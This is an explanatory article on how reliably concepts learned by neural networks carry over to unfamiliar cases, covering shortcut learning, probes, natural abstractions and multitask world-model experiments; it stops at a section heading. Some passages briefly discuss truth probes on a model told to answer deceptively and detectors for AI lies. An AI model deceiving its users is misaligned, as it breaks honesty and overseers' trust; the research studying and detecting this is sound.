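# Out-of-distribution reliability of concepts learned by AI systems

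## What it means for a learned concept to hold outside the training data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and in the process the network forms internal distinctions, such as between true and false statements or between pictures with and without a cow. Researchers call these distinctions concepts. A concept's out-of-distribution reliability is how often it still sorts cases correctly when they are unlike the examples it was learned from.

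People constantly rely on learned concepts to hold outside the training data. A hospital runs a diagnostic model on patients and scanners that differ from those in the training records. A developer trains a deception detector on simple staged lies, then uses it to check a system for lies that nobody staged. Researchers disagree about how well this should work. Some expect good concepts to carry over because the world itself supports certain summaries, called natural abstractions, that many different learners would arrive at. Others see a trained network as a patchwork of rules that fit the training data and little else. Still others think human and machine concepts agree only under the conditions that the two have shared.

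### From examples to concepts

Gradient descent trains a neural network by making many small corrections to its weights. The network turns an input into an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. Calculus then gives the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if any one weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this, often millions of times. For a language model, the desired output is mostly the next word of some text. Developers usually add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data.

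A model's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and their relative frequency. If a model learned from photographs of cows in meadows, a new photograph of a cow in a meadow comes from the same distribution. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) if cases like it were absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases the model is now used on.

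As a network processes an input, it computes successive lists of numbers called activations. A list of *d* numbers marks a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and most research on concepts looks for structure in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that remains identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Many concepts seem to correspond to a concept direction, along which the concept's presence rises or falls. To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the products. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation. It works for many concepts, but researchers have found others that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts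 of the space.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that when a concept is represented as a list of numbers, no number has a meaning alone. The meaning comes from how the list relates to other lists and from the computations that use it. If so, a concept holds on an unfamiliar case only if the activations move in the right direction and the rest of the network uses that movement correctly.

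The standard tool for finding concepts is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's activations. It is often just a weighted sum of those activations. Probes are usually scored by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

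Concepts can also combine into a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and how it changes. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Such a model is like a street map, which still gives a route when a road closes, while a memorised list of routes may not. Whether any of this amounts to "having concepts" in the human sense remains open, and *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that current systems succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural mind. Here, "concept" means only a distinction that a model represents internally and can use across many inputs.

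### The ways a case can be unfamiliar

For a network that learned "cow" from ordinary photographs, the mildest change is a new surface form, such as an ink drawing or a photograph taken in fog. This is an example of covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines in the standard way as a change in the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, while the rule that links inputs to labels, *p(y|x)*, stays the same.

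A cow on a beach poses a different problem from a cow in fog. The training photographs showed cows on grass, so grass was evidence of a cow in those photographs, but it is not evidence of one in general. This is a spurious correlation. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) use the same example, of a network that recognises cows only because they consistently appear against green. Formally, a broken correlation can also count as covariate shift, but it does more harm than fog because the missing grass is treated as evidence for the wrong answer, while fog only removes evidence.

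New combinations put familiar parts together in unfamiliar ways, such as a cow on a staircase. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical example of a medical question that combines an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a format the model has not seen. New entities are things absent from the training data, such as a drug that came to market later. Models can make errors on them even when the input shows everything relevant. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images match objects much better when the objects are familiar and have names, even when the activations contain the information needed to match the unnamed ones. In a new task, the objects may be familiar but the model has to do something different with them, such as estimating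 how far away cows are instead of labelling them.

Lastly, someone may optimise against the concept by searching for inputs that contain no cow but make the network output "cow". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) classes such attacks as a type of distribution shift. That is defensible, but an attacker deliberately looks for the network's errors, which matters for safety because fog and beaches occur regardless of where those errors are. An attack could therefore expose a concept that fails on only one input in a million, even if the concept passes every other test in this list.

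### Why the training data leave the rule open

A tiny example shows how a network can learn its training data perfectly and still get the concept wrong. Two facts describe each picture. The shape *s* is +1 for a cow and −1 for no cow, and the background *b* is +1 for grass and −1 for anything else. In every training picture the two agree. The correct label equals *s*. The background fills more of the picture, so let it enter the network three times as large: the inputs are *s* and 3*b*. The network computes a score,

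score = w₁ · s + w₂ · 3b,

and a positive score means "cow".

Fitting the training pictures requires w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns. The solutions include w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which uses only shape, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = ⅓, which uses only background, and infinitely many mixtures of the two. More pictures of the same kind would not rule out any of these solutions.

Gradient descent nevertheless reaches one particular solution. Each correction to the weights is a multiple of an input, and every input here is (1, 3) or (−1, −3). Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3, and the only such pair that fits is 0.1 and 0.3. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) states the general result that gradient descent on squared error, when started at zero with small enough steps, converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.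 Here that sum is 0.1, compared with 1 for the shape-only rule.

For a cow in a meadow, the network's score is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which is exactly right. Reversing the background changes the score to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, a wrong answer almost as far from zero as the right one.

The labels did not force this outcome. If the background feature had been a third of the size of the shape feature, the same procedure on the same pictures and labels would have given weights of 0.9 for shape and 0.3 for background, and a score of 0.8 for the cow on the beach. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that the optimiser matters too. A method that sets one weight at a time to its best value would use only shape or only background, depending on which weight it set first. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to adopt certain kinds of rule when the data allow several.

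The effect of size also appears in larger networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) built datasets with two features and varied separately how well each one predicted the label and how large it was in the input. When one feature was large enough relative to the other, nonlinear networks relied on it even if it predicted the label less well. The linear models, however, were nearly unbiased. This apparent conflict with the example above probably arises because the two features in these datasets sometimes indicated different labels.

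A single training picture of a cow on a beach adds the equation w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, which together with the earlier equation leaves only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the right rule. Training still takes time to reach that rule. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), the error along a given direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, t is time and λ is an eigenvalue, which in this example measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction. λ is large for common patterns and small for rare exceptions. If 1% of the pictures break the pattern, the two values of λ are about 9.96 and 0.036, so the correction that separates shape from background is roughly 280 times slower than the rest.

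| Share of pictures where shape and background disagree | Cow on grass, score after 1 step | Cow on beach, score after 1 step | Steps until the cow on the beach scores above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1.00 | −0.80 | never |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.78 | about 163 |
| 5% | 0.91 | −0.71 | about 32 |

Each step uses all the pictures, with a step size of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss. In the 1% row, the network classifies 99% of its training pictures correctly after one step, so someone watching only the average accuracy would reasonably stop training there. The 5% row has the same proportions as Waterbirds, a standard test that Lim and colleagues use, in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water.

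Real training goes less well than in this example, where the pictures differ only in *s* and *b*. Lim and colleagues prove that when the cases within each group vary, the more common feature keeps extra influence in a linear network even after training has converged. They also describe how networks can fit the exceptional training cases almost perfectly and still misclassify new exceptions, a familiar symptom of shortcut learning.

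### Three failures that look alike

If a test returns "no cow" for the cow on the beach, the network may lack the concept, in which case nothing in its activations separates cows from their surroundings. It may also have the concept but not use it. If the result came from a probe, the probe may have misread a concept that the network has.

The small network above receives *s* unaltered, so it could read shape perfectly, but the background outweighs shape in its score. A probe can fail in the same way. If a researcher trains a linear probe for shape with the same method on the same pictures, where shape and background agree, the probe will get the same weights of 0.1 and 0.3. It will then output "no cow" for the beach picture even though *s* = 1. The probe is a learned concept too, and its training data can also leave open which feature it tracks. Barez and colleagues list "the probe did badly,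 so the property is absent" among the inferences that probing does not support.

Unused concepts are common in real networks. Kirichenko and Izmailov (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained on data with spurious correlations had also learned the proper features, but that the final layer gave the spurious ones too much weight. Retraining only that layer matched or beat the best specialised methods of the time. For factual knowledge, *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three language models ranked right answers above wrong ones internally and in their outputs. The internal ranking was better by a relative 40% on average. For some questions, a model internally ranked the right answer perfectly but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

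Distinguishing these failures matters in practice because they need different remedies. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) examines whether a model that misjudges a traffic light never encoded the red, or encoded it but didn't use it in its answer. The first failure calls for better visual processing, and the second for better use of the information already encoded. If only the probe used to detect that information is at fault, the model needs no repair. Because the probe is imperfect, the paper derives bounds on how common each failure is instead of a single figure.

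The information a probe can read from a model may also overlap only partly with the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 candidate features and ranked them separately by alignment with the probe and by effect on the model's answer. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5% on statements that had not been used for the ranking, so the order of the effects looks more certain than the size of the difference.

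Researchers test the reliability of a concept in four ways. They can observe behaviour on shifted cases, which is easy but cannot by itself distinguish the three failures. They can apply a probe to the activations, which shows what information can be read from them. They can delete the activations' component along a concept direction, or replace it with the component from another input, and check whether the output changes. A change shows that the model uses that component, but the absence of one proves little because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. Finally, they can adapt the model to a new task by retraining a small part of it. Success with little new data suggests that the model had already learned the concept, though it may have learned it from the new data.

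### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

All of this assumes that someone can tell which cases lie outside the training distribution. That is easy when the training data is a few thousand labelled photographs, but for models trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard even to define what counts as outside. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is ill-defined for open-vocabulary models, and that most developers don't release their training data. They instead count an object as out-of-distribution when it is marginal to its scene or has an atypical form, and they find such objects by looking for weak scores from several existing image–text models. Models perform worse on the resulting benchmark, but some of the drop comes from how the objects were selected, since cases that are hard for some models are likely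 to be hard for similar ones.

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, did remarkably well on sketches and other renditions that earlier image classifiers had handled poorly. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images, retrained the model, and found no significant loss in performance. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead restricted the training set to natural photographs, which removed all renditions, and performance on renditions fell markedly at every scale tried. The two results are compatible because CLIP needed some renditions in its training data, but not close lookalikes of the test images. The test images had therefore never been far outside the original training distribution.

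The same problem is harder to see in text, because a benchmark whose every sentence is new can still consist largely of problems like those in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem as a test item in different words, in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. The search covered all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the web-scale text. It found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Training on such duplicates also raises scores on problems they do not duplicate. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions of half of a reasoning test raised accuracy on the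 other half by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy on a related test did not change, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance on that test from the start.

One alternative is to use the model rather than the data to judge whether an input is OOD, for instance through perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions. Another is to replace the single boundary with one for each stage of training. Wang and colleagues take this approach, calling an input OOD for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary by the standards of the web text but unheard of in the instruction data, in which case the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the relevant knowledge. This definition still assumes that the conditions of use are fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence*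 (2026) observes that a deployed language model influences the inputs it will receive next, and that the scoring rule is also part of the distribution, because developers tune their models to whatever rule is in use.

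## The view that learned concepts follow the structure of the world

On one view, the structure of the world largely determines which concepts a learner forms. A network that predicts its data well acquires concepts such as "cow" and "temperature" because few other summaries predict as well, and these concepts carry over to new cases because the same structure is present there. If this view is right, it matters less that it is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model.

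### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave this view its best-known form in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
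- Convergence: a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

The case for abstractability comes from physics. A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, in a box of bouncing balls, any small uncertainty about where the balls started grows with each collision, until an observer can no longer usefully predict where a particular ball is. The energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so they are all that the observer can still know. "Far away" can therefore mean later in time as well as distant in space.

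If a concept is a summary of this kind, there is good reason to expect it to work on unfamiliar cases. For example, energy would be conserved even in a box that nobody has built. It is much less clear that the argument covers concepts such as deception, for which nobody has an equivalent of the conservation law.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some everyday evidence that different learners converge on the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to pick out its meaning from all the conceivable ones, so they must already have a short list of candidates. Researchers also find many apparently human concepts inside neural networks, and they can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. Critics reply that similar training data and similar learners would produce the same agreement.

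Agreement between learners also doesn't guarantee reliability. Two copies of the small cow network described earlier would agree on every picture, and both would get the cow on the beach wrong. The hypothesis helps with unfamiliar cases only if learners agree because they have all found something that still holds in those cases.

### Natural latents and translation between learners

A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be certain that another learner's latents contain its own, whatever those other latents are. Their answer depends on how the first learner's latent, Λ, relates to two separate parts of the observations, X₁ and X₂.

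A natural latent Λ satisfies two conditions. The first is mediation, which requires that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The second is redundancy, which requires that either part, X₁ or X₂, is enough on its own to determine Λ. Real cases satisfy redundancy only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small remaining uncertainty about Λ, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, measured in bits.

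Suppose a tank of water is equally likely to be at any of sixteen whole-degree temperatures, from 11 to 26. Identifying one of sixteen possibilities takes four yes-or-no questions, so the initial uncertainty is 4 bits. Someone takes two batches of readings with a thermometer whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Given the true temperature, the errors in the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

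Redundancy depends on batch size. A single reading of 18.4 degrees leaves 17, 18, 19 and 20 all plausible. The average of 25 readings has a typical error of 0.2 degrees, which nearly always leaves only one whole number plausible.

| Readings in each batch | Uncertainty about the temperature after seeing one batch | Most uncertainty that could remain after seeing another learner's latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
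| 1 | 1.9 bits | 3.8 bits |
| 9 | 0.45 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 25 | 0.05 bits | 0.09 bits |

The last column applies the theorem to a second learner that has no concept of temperature and explains the readings with another variable, such as the length of a column of mercury. If both learners predict the same distribution of readings, and the second learner's variable also mediates between the batches, then that variable must determine the temperature to within the uncertainty shown. With batches of 25, it determines the temperature almost exactly. With single readings, the limit is close to the initial 4 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large batches for this reason.

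Each batch determines the temperature, and a mediator accounts for everything the two batches share, so the second learner's latent must include the temperature. It may also contain other things, such as the colour of the tank. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee translation. The second learner could use the whole first batch as its latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or it could use the whole second batch. A latent that can be translated in both cases must be recoverable from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners' latents are natural, each determines the other.

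These assumptions are demanding. The learners must already agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, they must divide the observations in the same way, and the second learner's latent must fully explain the connection between the parts. Many distributions have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't cover how a network learns, so a network that predicts well in some other way might never represent the latent.

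The guarantee does not hold outside the shared distribution either, as the cow pictures show. In the training pictures, the shape and the background always agree. If X₁ is the shape and X₂ is the background, the value they share is a perfect natural latent, because each part determines it and nothing else connects them. This latent means "cow in a meadow". For a cow on a beach, the two parts give different values, so the latent has no correct value.

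A better choice of parts helps. A companion post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, compares several sets of a thousand or more randomly chosen dogs, so the latent is whatever large samples of dogs have in common. But if every dog in the data stood on grass, the latent would include grass too. Natural latents carry over to new settings when the constraint that links the parts lasts, as with temperature in a gas, and the training data alone may not show which constraints last.

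### Measuring whether networks agree

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a related proposal about actual networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that networks trained on diverse data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different architectures or one learned from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that appearances reflect an underlying reality. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, quotes one of their explanations, the multitask scaling hypothesis that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them.

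Testing this requires a way to compare networks whose activations have different numbers of dimensions and no common axes. A standard method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares relations between inputs instead. Researchers run the same inputs through both networks. For each network, they subtract the average activation and build a table of how similar every input's activations are to every other's. If the two tables are K and L, then

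CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The simplest version of HSIC multiplies the matching entries of two tables and adds the products. The result is 1 if the two networks arrange the inputs identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

If one network places three cities along a line at −1, 0 and 1, a second network that places them at −2, 0 and 2 along another axis has a CKA of 1 with the first. A third network that swaps the last two cities, placing them at −1, 1 and 0, has a CKA of only 0.25 with the first.

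In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) applied a corrected form of CKA to 23 language models from six families. They checked the scores against 200 random shufflings, since raw scores can be high by chance. They mainly studied how context changes a concept. They placed about 1,000 words first in a neutral prompt and then in prompts about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes, and recorded how far and in what direction each word's activations moved.

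The largest single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in this movement. But the pattern of movements was similar across models, and Hu and colleagues could use one model's pattern to predict, well above chance, how held-out words moved in another. Models with higher scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU were more similar to the most capable model tested, Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was weaker (0.31) and not statistically significant. This fits the idea that better models converge, but Hu and colleagues note that the more capable models may also have had better training data, and their data may have been more alike.

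This gives some support to the case for carry-over, because a concept that changed unpredictably with context would be hard to rely on anywhere. But a CKA score covers only the inputs used to compute it, which here were ordinary English words in simple prompts. Two networks could score highly on these and still represent more unusual inputs differently.

### Training on many tasks can recover hidden variables

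*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that training would find the world's variables under certain conditions. In the paper's setting, *d* hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1, generate the data through a function that can be complicated but loses no information. The network learns to solve many tasks based on the data without ever seeing the hidden variables.

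The data alone do not determine what those variables are. Let z₁ be +1 if a picture contains a cow and −1 if it does not, and let z₂ be +1 if it was taken by day and −1 if by night. Another learner could keep z₁ but replace z₂ with the product z₁z₂, which is +1 for pictures with cows taken by day and pictures without cows taken by night. This is a bizarre concept, but the pair (z₁, z₁z₂) contains the same information as (z₁, z₂).

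To break the tie, Zhang and colleagues assume an inductive bias towards low-degree functions. Any function of variables that equal ±1 is a sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. "Is it day?" has degree 1 for a learner that represents z₂, but degree 2 for a learner with the bizarre pair, because that learner has to multiply its two variables. The bizarre pair has the advantage on the task "is this a cow by day or something else by night?", where it needs only degree 1.

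If every possible task is equally likely, these advantages cancel out and no representation is simpler than another on average. Zhang and colleagues show that even a slight preference for tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables makes a representation based on those variables simpler on average. In the limit of infinitely many tasks, the solution with the lowest total degree recovers every hidden variable, though their order may change and some signs may flip. With one task, the bias never favours a separate representation, because solving the task directly is at least as simple. A shared representation is simpler only when several tasks can use it, which agrees with the multitask scaling hypothesis.

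The proof counts against a strong reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the "true" variables are the ones in which the training tasks tend to be simple. If people mostly set tasks about the category "cows by day and other things by night", the same theorem would imply that the network learns that category. The structure the network finds therefore comes partly from the world and partly from the tasks its trainers choose.

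The result also requires that every combination of hidden values has some chance of appearing in training, and that the answer to some tasks is a single hidden variable, although these tasks can be very rare. The network must also find the lowest-degree solution, and its architecture must suit the tasks. With unsuitable building blocks, the lowest-degree solution can be a scrambled version of the hidden variables.

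Zhang and colleagues provide a guarantee beyond the training distribution. In their new task, the training examples include only cases where at most *r* of the hidden variables equal −1, while the test includes all combinations. If the hidden variables make the task sufficiently simpler, a network that has recovered them makes no errors on the test. The simplest direct solution fits the training examples just as well, but its mean squared error on the test is above 1. The right answers are all +1 or −1, so always answering 0 would give a lower error.

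However, this guarantee assumes the network has already recovered the hidden variables, and the theorem about recovery requires every combination to appear in training. The shift is in the examples for the new task, not in the data used to learn the concepts. So the result supports using well-learned concepts on unfamiliar problems, but it does not cover learning the concepts from narrow data.

Extrapolation also depends on architecture in practice. A standard network built from ReLU units, which compute straight lines with a bend, can fit a curve such as x² closely within the training range but miss it badly outside. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the units in each layer with ones that compute x or x², and the networks extrapolated polynomials much better. The same change reduced errors when a network predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and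 sizes. Both the original and the modified network had almost no training error, so the difference showed only in the unfamiliar cases. These were small demonstrations, and units that suit polynomials and simple mechanics may do little for a concept such as deception.

### What an agent must know to reach varied goals

One can also ask what a system must contain to behave as well as it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of goals has an accurate model of its environment encoded in its behaviour. They define a world model as an estimate of each transition probability, which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

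The proof shows how to work out a probability from an agent's choices between goals. Suppose that pressing a lever turns on a light with probability 0.3. The agent can pursue one of two goals over 100 presses: see the light turn on at most *k* times, or see it turn on more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of them. An ideal agent picks the first goal when *k* is 30 or more and the second when *k* is smaller. An outsider who varies *k* and watches where the choice changes can work out that the probability is 0.3 without pressing the lever.

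Real agents make mistakes. Richens and colleagues describe an agent by two numbers: *n*, the greatest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and δ, its maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the lever, with *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.05. The limit shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have a good model if it can manage very long goals. The limit does not apply to an agent that only ever has to get its next step right. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

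The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which include many out-of-distribution cases. If P is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the permitted error is also about 0.01, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The original proof covers only agents that never act at random and can observe the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, though agents that act at random must have a failure rate below one half. It also shows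 that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

This guarantee extends to goals outside the training distribution, since an accurate model of the environment can in principle support plans for goals the agent has never pursued. It does not extend to new environments, because the theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change.

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that an agent that performs well under a large set of distribution shifts, or changes in its environment, must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning one that represents which things influence which. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. For example, if two dials on a machine always move together, an operator can run it for years without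 knowing which dial drives the other, but will need to know if someone disconnects one.

Both theorems assume a competent agent and conclude that it has the right kind of model. They give no reason to expect that gradient descent will produce an agent that copes with shifts. The theorem about shifts takes good performance on unfamiliar cases as its premise, so it is little help in predicting whether a concept will hold on such cases. Neither theorem shows where in the agent the model is. Richens and colleagues recover it by querying the agent, and they stress that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A probe might find no matching concept direction in the activations.

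### A test in a world of 5,075 cities

Theorems about convergence should be tested in a world that the researcher knows exactly. Park built such a world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to answer questions about the cities, which appeared only as arbitrary code numbers. In a typical question, the network had to give the distance between city 0865 and city 4879, which is 769. The seven tasks involve distances, angles, compass directions, the areas and perimeters of shapes, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. Every answer depends on the cities' coordinates, which the networks never saw.

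A linear probe could mostly recover the cities' coordinates from the activations of networks trained on a single task, but the arrangement of those activations varied a great deal with the task. Training on distance produced thread-like structures, training on angles produced a curved sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. Networks trained on the same task from different random starting points could also differ substantially. The networks reached high accuracy on every task except the crossing task, which none learned when trained on it alone, so accurate performance on one task did not require a common representation.

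Training on several tasks made the networks' representations more alike. Park compared networks trained on one, two or three tasks, using only pairs that had no task in common. The average similarity between their representations, measured by CKA, rose with the number of tasks and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. For example, a network trained on distance and area arranged the cities much like one trained on angles and perimeters. Differences between random starting points also shrank, and networks could now learn the crossing task if they were trained on any other task alongside it. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation in the activations showed a recognisable map of the world.

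This is good evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, and it is cleaner than any available from large language models, whose training data overlap to an unknown degree. The tasks and their answers differed, so the main remaining explanation for the similarity is the geography behind them. But every network learned about the same cities and had the same architecture, so Park describes the support for the Platonic hypothesis as partial.

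Next, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, to the world. Park then fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of a single task involving these cities, mixed with some of the old data to prevent forgetting and a small set of examples from the other tasks. If the network used one shared map, learning where Atlantis is from one task should have let it answer all the other kinds of question about Atlantis.

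The outcome depended on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on angles improved answers about Atlantis on every task. After fine-tuning on distances, the network could answer questions about distances to Atlantis but no other questions about it. The networks trained on single tasks may help explain the difference, because distance had produced the representation least like the others. Park calls such tasks divergent. In general, the more alike two tasks' representations were in the single-task networks, the better new knowledge spread from one task to the other in the seven-task network, although the relationship was loose.

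Adding a second task did not solve the problem. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks and predicted that each pair would do as well on any given task as the better of its two members. Pairs that included distance regularly did worse, so the distance examples were harmful. Park then trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the real cities to read coordinates from the network's internal representations, and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when fine-tuning had included distance as when it had not. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

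Park suggests that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in parts of the activation space that the other tasks do not use. On this account, a network can use a shared map to answer questions while gradient descent fails to update that map. The experiments do not establish this mechanism, and distance was the only divergent task among them. It is also unclear whether large models trained on natural data behave the same way.

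The first half of the study gives some support to the view that learned concepts follow the structure of the world. Networks trained on enough varied tasks learned the geography that all the tasks had in common, although they were never shown it. The Atlantis results limit that support, because a high CKA and a readable map describe how a network represents the cities it already knows, and neither guaranteed that the network could integrate a new one. Experiments on planetary orbits similarly found that models that predicted well did not necessarily adapt well.

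The network could not tell from Atlantis's code number where the new city was, and had to learn this from further training. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how well it would apply an existing concept to an odd input, such as a picture of a cow on a beach, which contains everything needed to recognise the cow. The failure is more relevant to new entities, such as a recently approved drug. If large models behave like Park's small ones, a developer who fine-tunes a model on the drug's dosage cannot assume that its answers about the drug's interactions will also improve.

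## The view that learned concepts are patchworks fitted to the training data

Park's seven-task network learned a recognisable map of the world, but it did not add new cities to that map when the only data it had on them was distances. Some researchers expect similar gaps in most trained networks. They think training produces many narrow rules, each of which lowers the error on some part of the data, and that what looks like one concept may be a collection of these rules. A case unlike the training data may then trigger the wrong rule, or none.

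### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails under other conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the position instead of the shape, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer indicated the shape.

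A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Which rule is easy to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to predict whether a patient had the disease. Image classifiers also relied heavily on texture, so they labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". These networks did generalise, but in ways people had not intended, such as labelling an abstract pattern "guitar" with high confidence.

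In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes a network that learned from screen images to play the video game Breakout very well. In the game, the player moves a paddle to bat a ball against a wall of bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, although a human player would hardly notice the change. Mitchell concludes that the network had not learned the concepts "paddle", "ball" or "brick", only arrangements of pixels specific to the original game.

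The Breakout variations come from *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), which also included versions with a wall in the middle of the screen and with juggling. The paper's system learned cause-and-effect rules about objects from the standard game and then played the variations with no further training, but it relied on a separate vision system to pick out the objects. The experiment therefore shows how much object concepts help once a system has them, but gives little evidence about whether a network could learn them from pixels.

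### Why simple features win

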